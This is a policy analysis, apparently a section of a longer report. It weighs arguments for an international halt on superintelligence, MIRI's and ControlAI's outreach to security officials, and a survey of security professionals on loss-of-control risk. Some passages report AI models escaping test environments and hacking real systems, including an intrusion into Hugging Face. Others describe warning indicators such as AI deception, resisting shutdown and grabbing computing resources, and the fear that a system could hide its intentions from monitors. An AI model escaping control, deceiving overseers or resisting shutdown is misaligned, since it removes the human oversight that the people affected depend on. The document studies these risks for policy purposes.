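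These thresholds look low, partly because in this model, when both states pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence safely. Alignment pessimists doubt that anybody knows how to do that. If a mutual pause were instead a halt, so that nobody got superintelligence, as in the worked example, a 15% risk would deter a state from racing alone only if catastrophe were about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good.

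Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each government as a single rational player, although an American president also has to win elections. They also assume that both sides know how bad a catastrophe would be, and suggest giving each side its own beliefs about this in later models. The proposal to win a halt through security officials depends on those beliefs.

They do argue that governments have begun to see the cost as higher. As evidence they cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order and the AI safety institutes that several countries set up in 2023 and 2024. This shows that officials came to think AI worth studying. It doesn't show that they think catastrophe would be several times worse than victory would be good, and a safety institute is a cheap precaution that a government can take while racing. Rendall and colleagues, writing a few months later,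 find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. (The two papers share an author, Leonard Dung, and two of the people behind the moratorium paper work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one.)

Other modellers also start from a race and have to explain how it could stop. In Root's (2026) model, from *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China sabotage each other, although both would grow faster by cooperating. Powerful new weapons and the option of striking first make matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment. Investment theory predicts that people will wait when the outcome is very uncertain. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, asks why both countries are instead speeding up, even though they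 publicly acknowledge that AI could cause a global catastrophe.

### Doubts that superintelligence would be decisive

Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on superintelligence being able to defeat a superpower, and many security experts don't believe it could. In Perry World House's collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that no AI is likely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. North Korea's economy is tiny and its population is 2% of China's, but its nuclear weapons make it dangerous to invade. A rich country with superintelligent advisers would still face that danger.

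To escape it, the country would need either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, airborne bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, with no chance to rehearse the whole operation, and the enemy could add decoys. Even a perfect missile shield might not be enough. Fearon notes that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across borders, and asks why they couldn't do the same with small nuclear devices.

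Leopold Aschenbrenner takes the opposite view. According to LawAI, a legal research group, he expects superintelligence to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. LawAI is unsure who is right. Fearon would ask who would build the drones, since even a brilliant design needs factories, and an army must make thousands of further decisions before it can use a new weapon.

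Fearon also considers the possibility that superintelligence could do almost anything, such as brainwashing the people who guard the missiles. In that case, racing would make no sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. The rational response would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. This is close to Katzke and Futerman's conclusion, although Fearon thinks the premise is far-fetched. Rendall and colleagues object that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare humans speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

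*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) is more dismissive. Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and international relations, puts the chance of AGI by 2030 or even 2041 at about zero, arguing that computers lack the judgement that guides decisions in war. Lindsay also thinks AI companies, defence contractors and the officials who buy weapons all profit from exaggerating the threat. This suspicion is reasonable, but it applies more easily to people who promote an AI race than to people who want to stop one. The forecast is harder to defend in late 2026. Rendall and colleagues note that AI systems already do a crucial share of the programming for new AI, and think this may be the start of the self-improvement that would lead to superintelligence.

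Doubts about decisive advantage weaken the case for racing at least as much as the case for a halt. In the worked example, suppose superintelligence would be only a tenth as useful against a rival, so that W and L fall to 10. If an AI that escaped control would also do only a tenth of the damage, C falls to 90. The threshold stays at 10%, but much less is at stake, and an official could reasonably ignore the subject. But the damage might not shrink in proportion. Fearon's submarines and buried stockpiles deter governments because governments have cities to lose, and there is no obvious reason they would deter a computer program. An escaped AI might also kill most people with engineered diseases without defeating an army. If W and L are 10 and C is still 900, halting is the better choice once the risk passes about 1%.

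A government could therefore reject the idea of decisive advantage and still fear its own superintelligence, though not for the reason Katzke and Futerman give. It would need separate evidence that an AI could escape and do great harm. Fearon has no settled view on that, and is more worried that AI will help terrorists get weapons of mass destruction. Officials who are unsure also have options that the simple game leaves out. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States become more resilient to whatever happens, rather than try to win the race or restrict AI.

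### Trusting one's own side and fearing the other

An official may accept all the dangers described so far but think they apply mainly to foreign projects. Suppose American officials put the risk of losing control at 20% for a Chinese project and 5% for their own, and still think a two-way race would carry a 25% risk. Racing is then worth +50 to them if China halts. If China races, racing is worth −225 to them, compared with −260 for halting, so they should race either way. If Chinese officials are equally confident in their own engineers, they should race too, and both governments would end up with −225.

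Warnings about foreign carelessness could make this worse. To persuade such an official, an advocate would have to show that the home country's laboratories are likely to fail. Katzke and Futerman's argument about speed helps because even careful developers would struggle to control a sudden leap in ability.

Officials may also think that defeat by a rival would be as bad as extinction. Rendall and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. In the worked example, this means raising L from 100 to 900. The 10% threshold for racing against a halted rival doesn't change, because a state that races alone won't be defeated. But halting while the rival races now always brings −900, whether it ends in defeat or catastrophe. With the risks at 20% and 25%, joining the race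 brings −525, which is terrible but much better. With the risks at 20% and 30%, halting used to be best whatever the rival did. Now racing against a racing rival brings −550, so the states are back in an assurance game.

Mutual restraint is still possible, but it takes far more trust. A state that could have halted if it saw a 26% chance of its rival doing the same now needs to see a 79% chance. Katzke and Futerman write that the worse a mutual race is compared with mutual restraint, the weaker the verification states can tolerate. That is true if the race is worse because it endangers everyone more, but if it is worse because officials dread losing, they need stronger verification.

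Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational government chooses to build superintelligence. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. It therefore builds, because a 10% chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20% chance. Only a credible agreement that reduced the 20% would change its mind. Officials who reason this way need reassurance about China more than further warnings about AI, so a campaign that describes China as a threat to get their attention would make its own task harder.

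Officials can fear their own country's superintelligence without supporting a halt. Rendall and colleagues accept most of the case against racing, but doubt that restrictions would last, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available computers eventually. They would rather have governments cooperate on making AI safe and give away whatever they learn. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither country had anything to gain from the other losing control of its bombs.

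## How advocates put the case for a halt to security officials

An official who puts the risk of losing control of superintelligence at one in twenty may still have good reason to race to build it, so advocates of a halt have to do more than worry security officials. MIRI has tried to do this by writing long technical documents for specialists, and ControlAI by briefing legislators.

### MIRI's four scenarios

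Barnett and Scher wrote MIRI's May 2025 research agenda partly for what they call the US national security community. The agenda lists about 400 research questions and sorts most of them under four scenarios. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work and eventually use them. In US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. In Light-Touch, private companies continue much as they do now. In Threat of Sabotage, countries restrain each other by threatening to wreck each other's projects.

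Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on four dangers. One is lock-in, by which they mean the world getting stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
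| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher base these ratings on their own judgement and give no probabilities. The national project rates worst because the United States would have to stay ahead of its rivals, keep its models away from terrorists, avoid a war, control what it built, turn its lead into dominance over everyone else, and avoid a power grab at home. Barnett and Scher write that it would take a miracle for the resulting superintelligence to do what its developers intended.

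Advocates don't think Light-Touch can last. They expect rivals to steal companies' models because companies won't be able to protect them from foreign governments in time. Openly released models could also help terrorists make biological weapons, which look much easier to use than to defend against. Advocates expect that governments would eventually step in. They argue that Threat of Sabotage needs an awkward level of security, strong enough to keep terrorists out of AI projects but weak enough for rival states to monitor and interfere with them.

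A security official can follow most of this without an opinion on alignment, since theft, terrorism and war are familiar problems. But the agenda is also useful to an official who wants to race. Barnett and Scher call the national project reckless, yet they think it fairly likely, so they include research that might make it slightly safer. Their priority questions include how such a project might achieve a decisive advantage and how its leaders would realise that their strategy had become too dangerous. An official could commission work on the first question and ignore the second.

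### An off switch before a halt

Barnett and Scher mainly ask officials for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to shut down dangerous AI work anywhere in the world if governments decide to. They don't ask for an immediate halt because they see too little political will for one.

According to Barnett and Scher, governments would first need to handle emergencies, such as an AI that had copied itself out of its developer's computers and was trying to gain power. They would then need to hold a pause for months or years, and finally sustain a moratorium that might last decades. Somebody would also need the authority to order a halt, and Barnett and Scher suggest the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. They don't yet have a detailed design for carrying out a halt, and producing one is among their priorities.

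It is easier to win support for building tools that could stop AI training than for a halt itself. Someone who expects alignment to be easy might still want to be able to stop a terrorist group from training a dangerous model. AI company employees who wrote to Washington in July 2026 made a similar request, asking governments to build the tools "with international coordination" (Fortune, 2026).

However, a government can build the capacity to enforce a halt without wanting one. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that work on preventing proliferation and measuring rivals' capabilities would help a national AI project as well as a halt. A government that knew where all the world's AI chips were would be better able to enforce a universal halt, but also to stop its rivals while continuing its own development.

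### The agreement MIRI wants in the end

Scher and colleagues later described the halt itself, which they designed for two governments that distrust each other. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could add other powerful states. Each government could carry out its own checks on the other. The council couldn't rely on owners to declare their chips voluntarily, because each government would assume the other was hiding some.

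The agreement's most unusual part is its limit on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years developers could use a run of 10²² operations, which is small enough to need no approval, to match what a run at the proposed ban level of 10²⁴ achieves today. Inspectors who only counted chips would miss this progress, so monitoring would also cover the people who can do this research, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide, through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering.

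If a country openly defied the agreement, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the prohibited work. They might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had years of demonstrated success.

Scher and colleagues argue that leaders who understood the danger would find the will to act, and that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough. In the earlier worked example, 10% is only the break-even point, and many officials might need a higher estimate. Scher and colleagues offer them an easier start, with transparency and confidence-building measures first and the full agreement later, much as earlier arms control developed.

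### ControlAI's distinction between superintelligence and its precursors

Leahy and Alfour separate superintelligence from its precursors, by which they mean the chips, data centres, techniques and existing models that could help someone build it. They think every country should ban superintelligence at home, whatever others do, because nobody could control it and it might stage a coup. But armies, scientists and businesses already depend on the precursors. If the United States alone banned new data centres, it would weaken itself and leave China free to continue.

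The ban wouldn't stop American companies either, because they could build abroad or get more out of the chips they already have. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that training a model equivalent to GPT-2, an early OpenAI system, now costs about $73, compared with around $43,000 originally.

This distinction lets ControlAI tell a security audience that it isn't asking the country to give up any national strength. The argument works if superintelligence is almost certain to escape control. In the worked example, a country that is certain of catastrophe gets −900 whether it joins a rival's race or stays out, so a ban at home leaves it no worse off, though the ban doesn't save it unless the rival stops too. But an official who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% with one racer and 25% with two would still rather join a rival's race than stay out, and would see a one-sided ban on superintelligence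 as disarmament too.

Much of Leahy and Alfour's case is about China. They complain that American AI companies publish key techniques, let Chinese developers copy their models through public access, and lose employees to Chinese firms. By contrast, they say, nobody would let Lockheed Martin publish critical details of the F-35 fighter. An official could agree with all of this and still conclude that the government should impose military secrecy on AI companies and let them keep building. Leahy and Alfour also write that countries have a right to defend themselves against states that pursue superintelligence, which officials in Beijing could read as a threat.

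Miotti prefers the language of nuclear non-proliferation and calls for a "doctrine of superintelligence prevention". Superintelligence would be worse than a nuclear weapon in one respect, because it would pursue its own objectives without needing a human to use it. But governments could monitor the industry behind it. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and satellites can see large data centres. Miotti responds to Washington's lack of interest in a treaty by saying that people once doubted nuclear non-proliferation too, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. The comparison understates the difficulty of a halt, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five nuclear powers keep their bombs, whereas a halt would have to bind the countries closest to building superintelligence.

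### What lawmakers have endorsed

ControlAI says on its campaign's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, that it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. It has also briefed the British prime minister's office. In the United States, it counts more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff. Its lead in Canada, Ishual (2026), reported in late November in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* having personally briefed over 135 lawmakers there.

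These numbers are large for a small campaign, but briefing backbenchers is different from briefing an intelligence agency. The lawmakers have also not all endorsed the same thing.

| Text | Danger it names | What it asks for | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| British campaign statement | Extinction, and harm to national and global security | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | Over 125 |
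| Canadian campaign statement | Extinction, loss of human oversight, and harm to national security | An international agreement to prohibit superintelligence | Over 40 |
| Letter to the British prime minister, September 2026 | A "national and international security threat" | A ban in Britain and an international agreement | Over 70 |

The Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks for a ban, while someone who wants only safety tests for new models could sign the British version. A smaller share of the lawmakers briefed in Canada have signed. When ControlAI had briefed over 150 British parliamentarians, it had over 100 supporters, or roughly two for every three briefings. In Canada the figure is closer to three in ten. The gap may narrow, since the Canadian statement only became public in June 2026, but it is what one would expect if lawmakers are more willing to accept that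 superintelligence is a threat than to support a ban.

Briefings seem to matter more than messages from the public. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an outside assessment, estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers directly produced only five to ten supporters among lawmakers. ControlAI, however, tells visitors to its site that British lawmakers support it partly because of the thousands of messages they have received.

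In Britain, the campaign has progressed to proposed legislation. An amendment before the House of Commons in March 2026 was, according to the same assessment, the first proposed British law to recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The letter's signatories, who included 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a treaty. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

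### The few security veterans who have come forward

Few people with senior security careers have publicly backed a halt. The best known are Susan Rice and Mike Mullen. CyberScoop reported that they signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a prohibition, along with computer scientists, actors, businesspeople and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The statement would allow superintelligence once there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. That is close to MIRI's position, though a signatory could expect the consensus in three years instead of thirty.

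Jon Wolfsthal, who endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also belongs among the security figures who support a halt. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, is less clearly a supporter. In an endorsement for ControlAI, he warned that superintelligence could be catastrophic and wrote that "Control must come first", which might mean a halt or better safety rules.

Serving officials have expressed a narrower worry, about hacking. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency, as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. An official frightened by this could want better defences and a more powerful model rather than a halt. The Trump administration responded with voluntary reviews and export controls.

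A security background can also lead people to support the AI race. When members of Congress met AI experts, Eli Crane, a representative and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official on the panel, warned that the United States could lose its competitive edge if Congress didn't deal with key national security concerns, according to an account on Rep. Min's website.

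### Different words for different audiences

ControlAI leads with the risk of extinction when it addresses the general public. It opens its home page by comparing the risk from AI with nuclear war, and urges readers to contact their representatives. Scher and colleagues also mention mass unemployment as one of the problems a halt would give governments time to solve, but it isn't their main reason for wanting a halt.

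In a speech in Parliament quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, Sobel talked about sovereignty. Sobel said superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", under nobody's command and able to seize critical infrastructure. Britain, Sobel added, needed to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. For American security readers, Leahy and Alfour write about adversaries, stolen technology and "trust, but verify", Ronald Reagan's phrase about arms treaties with the Soviet Union. Some of this vocabulary also appears in the bill that Senator Sanders introduced, which covers AI able to overthrow the US government.

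The difference is mostly in emphasis. Barnett and Scher mention human extinction in the second sentence of an agenda meant for security specialists, and ControlAI's British and Canadian statements both cite extinction too. ControlAI also reuses its wording from country to country. One German version of its *Campaign Statement* said that protecting Germans from superintelligence must be a national security priority, and then called on Canada to negotiate the treaty.

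### Whether the security message hides the main point

A critic could object that security language hides the most important point, which is that the advocates fear a superintelligence built in California as much as one built abroad. Officials who hear that superintelligence would "compromise national security" may miss this and might support a national project to build it, believing they are acting on the warning.

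Advocates reply that they aren't hiding anything. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) describes telling lawmakers about the danger "without mincing words", and Yudkowsky and Soares argue against avoiding the subject of extinction. Advocates can also say that the security claim follows from the extinction claim, because anything that killed everyone would also destroy the state. Scher and colleagues add that people who aren't worried about misalignment can still support a halt to prevent war or terrorism, for example.

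Judging by the published texts, advocates mostly do not hide their fear of extinction, but an audience can hear about extinction and still misunderstand where the danger comes from. Allies who support a halt for other reasons may also withdraw their support early, once better safeguards have dealt with the danger they fear.

The British statement leaves room for this misunderstanding because it never explains how superintelligence would harm national security. The Canadian statement is clearer, and an official who wanted a national project could not easily sign it. It describes systems that could "escape human oversight" and asks the government to protect Canadians from superintelligence "at home and abroad", according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*.

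## What security professionals believe about losing control of AI

A few retired security officials have backed a halt, but that doesn't show how many of their colleagues share their fear of superintelligence. In a September 2026 survey, most of the security professionals who took part saw at least a one-in-ten chance of AI escaping human control within ten years. However, more of them worried about enemies misusing AI, and the results include nothing about a halt.

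### Who took part

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 111 people answered more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. 87% of the respondents worked for the US government or had done so, with a median of ten years' service. Nearly half of this group had worked at the Pentagon, a third in the Executive Office of the President and a fifth in the intelligence agencies. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. IST kept the answers confidential, so serving officials could give opinions they might not express in public.

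### How likely they think loss of control is

The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and 87% put the chance at 10% or more. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with many near one end or the other, so the median doesn't describe a common view.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AI match humans in all domains? | Median 2032; 80% expect it by 2035 |
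| When will superintelligence follow? | Median 2038; 20 people said never |
| Would reliable warning signs come before human-level AI? | 39% confident, 39% sceptical |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; 87% said at least 10% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050? | 26% said at least 10% |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most said below 1% |

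Respondents thought loss of control much more likely than catastrophe. Someone who saw a 33% chance of losing control by 2036 and a 3% chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people by 2050 must think that losing control has at most a 1 in 11 chance of causing such a catastrophe by then. Alignment pessimists expect a superintelligence that escaped control to kill everyone, so most respondents must have been imagining something much milder.

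The ten-year period in the question ends in 2036, two years before the median respondent expected superintelligence, so many respondents were probably thinking of the AI agents that companies already sell, or of their near successors. An official who fears losing control of such agents might ask for better ways to contain them and have no opinion on whether anyone should build superintelligence.

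It is also unclear how bad an event had to be to count as loss of control, and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) did not print the questionnaire with the results. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write only of AI operating "outside human control", which could include an AI agent that ran on stolen servers for a month before somebody found it. IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), adds that there would be no way to regain control, which matches what pessimists mean by loss of control.

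IST has sometimes overstated this result. Its press release presents the median estimate of 33% as a share of respondents, as if 33% of them expected AI to escape control. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Tkeshelashvili told the audience at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would happen within ten years. The median respondent thought it would probably not happen.

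### The 61% who see too much risk

IST compared each respondent's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe with the highest chance they thought society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading the world in AI. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. Of these, 61% put the risk at or above their limit, with 45% placing it in a higher range and 16% in the same range. The other 39% put it lower.

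The 61% is therefore 34 people, just under a third of the whole sample. Some of them chose the same range for their estimate and their limit, so their exact estimate might have been slightly below their limit. The question also covered any catastrophe that AI causes, which could include a terrorist using AI to design a virus, so someone who feared only terrorists could be among the 34.

Respondents differed widely in the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept. About a third set their limit below 1%, while 12% set it at 20% or more, and about a quarter were too uncertain to name a figure. Advocates who want to convince an official that the risk exceeds their limit would first have to find out what that limit is. In the earlier worked game, racing alone stops being worthwhile once the risk passes 10%, and only about a quarter of respondents put the chance of catastrophe that high.

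### Misuse comes first

When IST asked respondents to rank the main threats that AI poses to American national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries, such as using AI to make biological or cyber weapons, in their top three. Automated disinformation came second at 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually handing over decisions to AI tied for third at 39% each.

The last of these is the closest to loss of control, but it is slow and doesn't require superintelligence. One respondent worried about not knowing "what redundancies AI silently eliminated, and what human skills atrophied". Similarly, the top military fear was that AI would speed up operations until commanders couldn't keep up. People can address such problems by keeping humans in charge of particular decisions while companies keep building more capable models.

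An official who worries most about misuse could respond to warnings about superintelligence by trying to keep it away from America's enemies or stay ahead of them. Some respondents worried that hostile AI would erode American technological superiority.

A few respondents rejected the whole subject. One wrote that AGI and superintelligence were not useful concepts for making policy, and others suspected companies of defining them to attract investors. By contrast, another respondent complained that the security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI". Most of those who described what their colleagues fail to understand about AI thought their colleagues underestimated how fast it was improving.

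### What they want governments to do

When asked to choose between faster AI development and safety, respondents leaned slightly towards safety: 32% favoured safety (12% strongly), 29% favoured speed (2% strongly) and 38% wanted a balance.

Fear of losing control doesn't reliably make someone favour safety over speed. In the survey, 87% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of AI escaping control, but only 32% leaned towards safety, so at least half saw that much danger and still didn't lean towards safety. This ought to be the survey's most discouraging result for alignment pessimists.

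Whether people thought the risk of catastrophe had reached their own limit may better predict whether they leaned towards safety. About 35 people leaned towards safety and 34 thought the risk had reached their limit, and these could be largely the same people. IST hasn't reported the overlap, but it has invited outside researchers to analyse the data, so somebody could check.

About three-quarters of respondents thought testing AI models would be effective against catastrophic risks, and nearly as many thought technical safeguards would be. International coordination ranked last among the measures, with 44% rating it effective. This is awkward for advocates of a mutual halt, which would depend on international coordination more than on anything else.

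Yet 61% of respondents wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% were opposed. Some of the rest gave conditional answers, asking how anyone would enforce such agreements or suggesting informal norms first. Nearly all (96%) said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, 70% would forbid AI from starting military actions that could escalate a conflict between states, and 56% would forbid it from killing without human authorisation.

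These are all limits on weapons and uses, and a government could accept every one of them and still train a superintelligence. The same is true of regulation. The survey's most impressive figure on regulation, 93% support for some kind of regulatory standard for AI's cyber risks, comes from only 42 people, those who answered the cybersecurity questions. They disagreed about what kind of standard they wanted, and only 26% chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors.

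None of the survey's 58 findings concerns a halt. The closest is from a question about which kinds of AI should be a priority for developers. Only 10% chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind most likely to lead to superintelligence, while each of the other three combinations of generality and autonomy got between 22% and 28%. This suggests that few security professionals are eager for superintelligence. But preferring to spend money on other kinds of AI is a much weaker position than wanting a ban, and respondents might change their answer if they learned that China had chosen differently.

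Respondents also had high hopes for AI. More than half of those who described its greatest promise for humanity mentioned health, including cures for most diseases, and about 30 people expected much faster scientific discovery. Over a quarter looked forward to economic abundance or relief from work. Someone who expects these benefits to come from more capable systems would see a halt as a major loss.

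### How far to trust the sample

The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, has an interest in the results because it ran the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. It may have influenced which questions IST asked, although the survey didn't ask about a ban, and a funder seeking support for one would presumably have wanted that question included. The Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in surveys of this kind, helped design the survey and analyse the results.

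Recruitment is a bigger problem. IST invited people through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations and offered $150 to those who finished. More than 93% of the participants had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably includes too many people who think AI is important. The foreword suggests that the number of participants was meant to prevent bias in either direction, but recruiting more people in the same way would not make the sample more representative.

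The survey still shows that some security officials are capable of believing in the danger, which the case for a halt through the security establishment requires. Even if everyone who didn't respond thinks the chance of losing control is below 10%, roughly a quarter of the people IST invited put it at 10% or higher. The survey can't show how common this belief is among officers and analysts who never work on AI.

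The IST survey also doesn't show whether respondents think superintelligence endangers the country that builds it, which advocates need officials to believe. IST asked whether AI would escape human control, but the published results don't distinguish an American system from a Chinese one, so a respondent could put the risk at 50% because they distrust Chinese engineers.

The respondents might be more worried now. In July and August 2026, after the survey closed, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and acted against real computer systems. In one case, an OpenAI model got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tkeshelashvili was sure these incidents would have influenced the results. They might have raised estimates of the risk without changing anyone's preferred policy, because an AI agent escaping and hacking a company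 is also a reason to improve cybersecurity.

### What the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon have written

American intelligence agencies publish an unclassified list of threats every year. The *Annual Threat Assessment* of the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), published in March, gives AI about a page, after sections on drug cartels, migration, terrorism, missiles and the Arctic. The agencies write that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". In the next sentence they discuss the "first-mover advantage" the United States gets from leading the world in AI.

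In their assessment, US intelligence agencies note that engineers need to reduce the risks of AI autonomy before anyone widely deploys military and intelligence applications. Most of the page on AI is about its use in war, the importance of advanced chips and China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the page does not mention superintelligence. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) has a headline that might encourage an advocate of a halt, but its summary of the assessment is about combat and economic competition.

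This doesn't prove that the analysts dismiss the danger, because the assessment mainly covers threats over the coming year, and even the survey's worried respondents mostly expected human-level AI in the 2030s. But if the agencies have a longer-term assessment of superintelligence, the public hasn't seen it.

Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, went a little further when presenting the assessment to the Senate. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) spoke of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She told the senators that the statement gave the agencies' views rather than her personal views. The remark about machines was a single sentence in a long speech, and she proposed no action to address the threat.

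The Pentagon has taken a much more definite position. Its secretary issued a new AI strategy in a memo on 9 January, which describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells senior staff that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). An advocate of a halt would want officials to believe that imperfect alignment is the greater risk.

The memo's orders follow from this ranking. The armed forces must be able to use the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. One of seven priority projects will develop AI agents to help run battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. A new board will meet monthly to remove obstacles, and can waive any requirement not set by law. The secretary says staff should weigh risks "as if we were at war", and also wants to remove whatever slows testing and certification,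 which could mean faster testing or less of it.

However, the memo is about adopting AI that companies have already built, not about creating superintelligence. The secretary never defines alignment, and may have been thinking of unreliable software rather than a system that escapes. The strategy also addresses a complaint that many survey respondents share. Respondents most often named speed of response as a gap in America's defences against AI threats (59%), and many said that slow purchasing rules and a risk-averse culture hold back military AI. A respondent could fear losing control of AI and still welcome much of the memo.

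### What think tanks recommend

Loss of control has become a normal subject for security think tanks. *Sovereign Agents*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a path to irreversible loss of control in terms very sympathetic to pessimists. Euronews covered the report in November as a national security warning (*Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch*, 2026).

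Security professionals usually propose remedies more modest than a halt. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, calls for emergency plans like those for other disasters. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as a national security threat and offers policymakers tools to prepare for it. After the escapes of summer 2026, *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) argued for independent oversight of AI companies. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (CNAS, 2026), issued in March, before the escapes, advised the government on both goals.

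IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) has the most detailed proposal for watching the danger develop. It borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts would look for seven kinds of AI behaviour, such as deceiving people, resisting shutdown or acquiring computing resources without permission. All seven have already appeared in experiments, research or real use. The analysts would set a warning level from 0 to 5. Level 1 means the behaviour has appeared only in research, level 3 means a consistent pattern of incidents in real use, and level 5 means the controls have failed and the harm is widespread.

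Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly define loss of control more broadly than pessimists do. Their definition covers any case where the operator of an AI system can no longer prevent, limit or undo what the system does, even if somebody else could. But they also take the worst case seriously, and write that even a 5% chance of it should make the problem a national security priority.

For these researchers, the priority leads first to monitoring. An advocate could build on this by persuading governments to agree in advance to halt AI development at warning level 3 or 4. That might appeal to officials who are used to alert levels and don't want to stop development based on a forecast. It would work only if the danger grew gradually, as Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly expect. Alignment pessimists fear that a capable system would hide its intentions until people could no longer stop it, in which case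 the warning level might jump from 2 to 5. The survey's respondents were evenly divided on whether reliable warning signs would come even before human-level AI.

### The gap between judgment and action

Philip Reiner, who runs IST, and retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan write in the survey's foreword that security professionals have largely reached the right conclusions about AI, but that their institutions have failed to act on them. They call this gap "the finding underneath all other findings".

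The respondents described a government that has too few technical experts of its own and has to rely on AI companies to say what their products can do. They also knew of no procedure for deciding how to respond to a warning sign. An analyst convinced that a model was about to escape control would have nobody obvious to tell, and no agreed point at which a senior official had to respond. One respondent expected safety to "continue to occupy a back seat" because of political pressure to deregulate.

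Institutions also have duties that individuals can set aside when they answer a confidential survey. The Pentagon exists to win wars, and its secretary answers to a president who wants American dominance in AI. A colonel who privately puts the chance of losing control at 33% still has to get new models to the troops within 30 days. Many respondents have left government and can't change its policy. The White House's response in autumn 2026 relied on voluntary commitments from companies.

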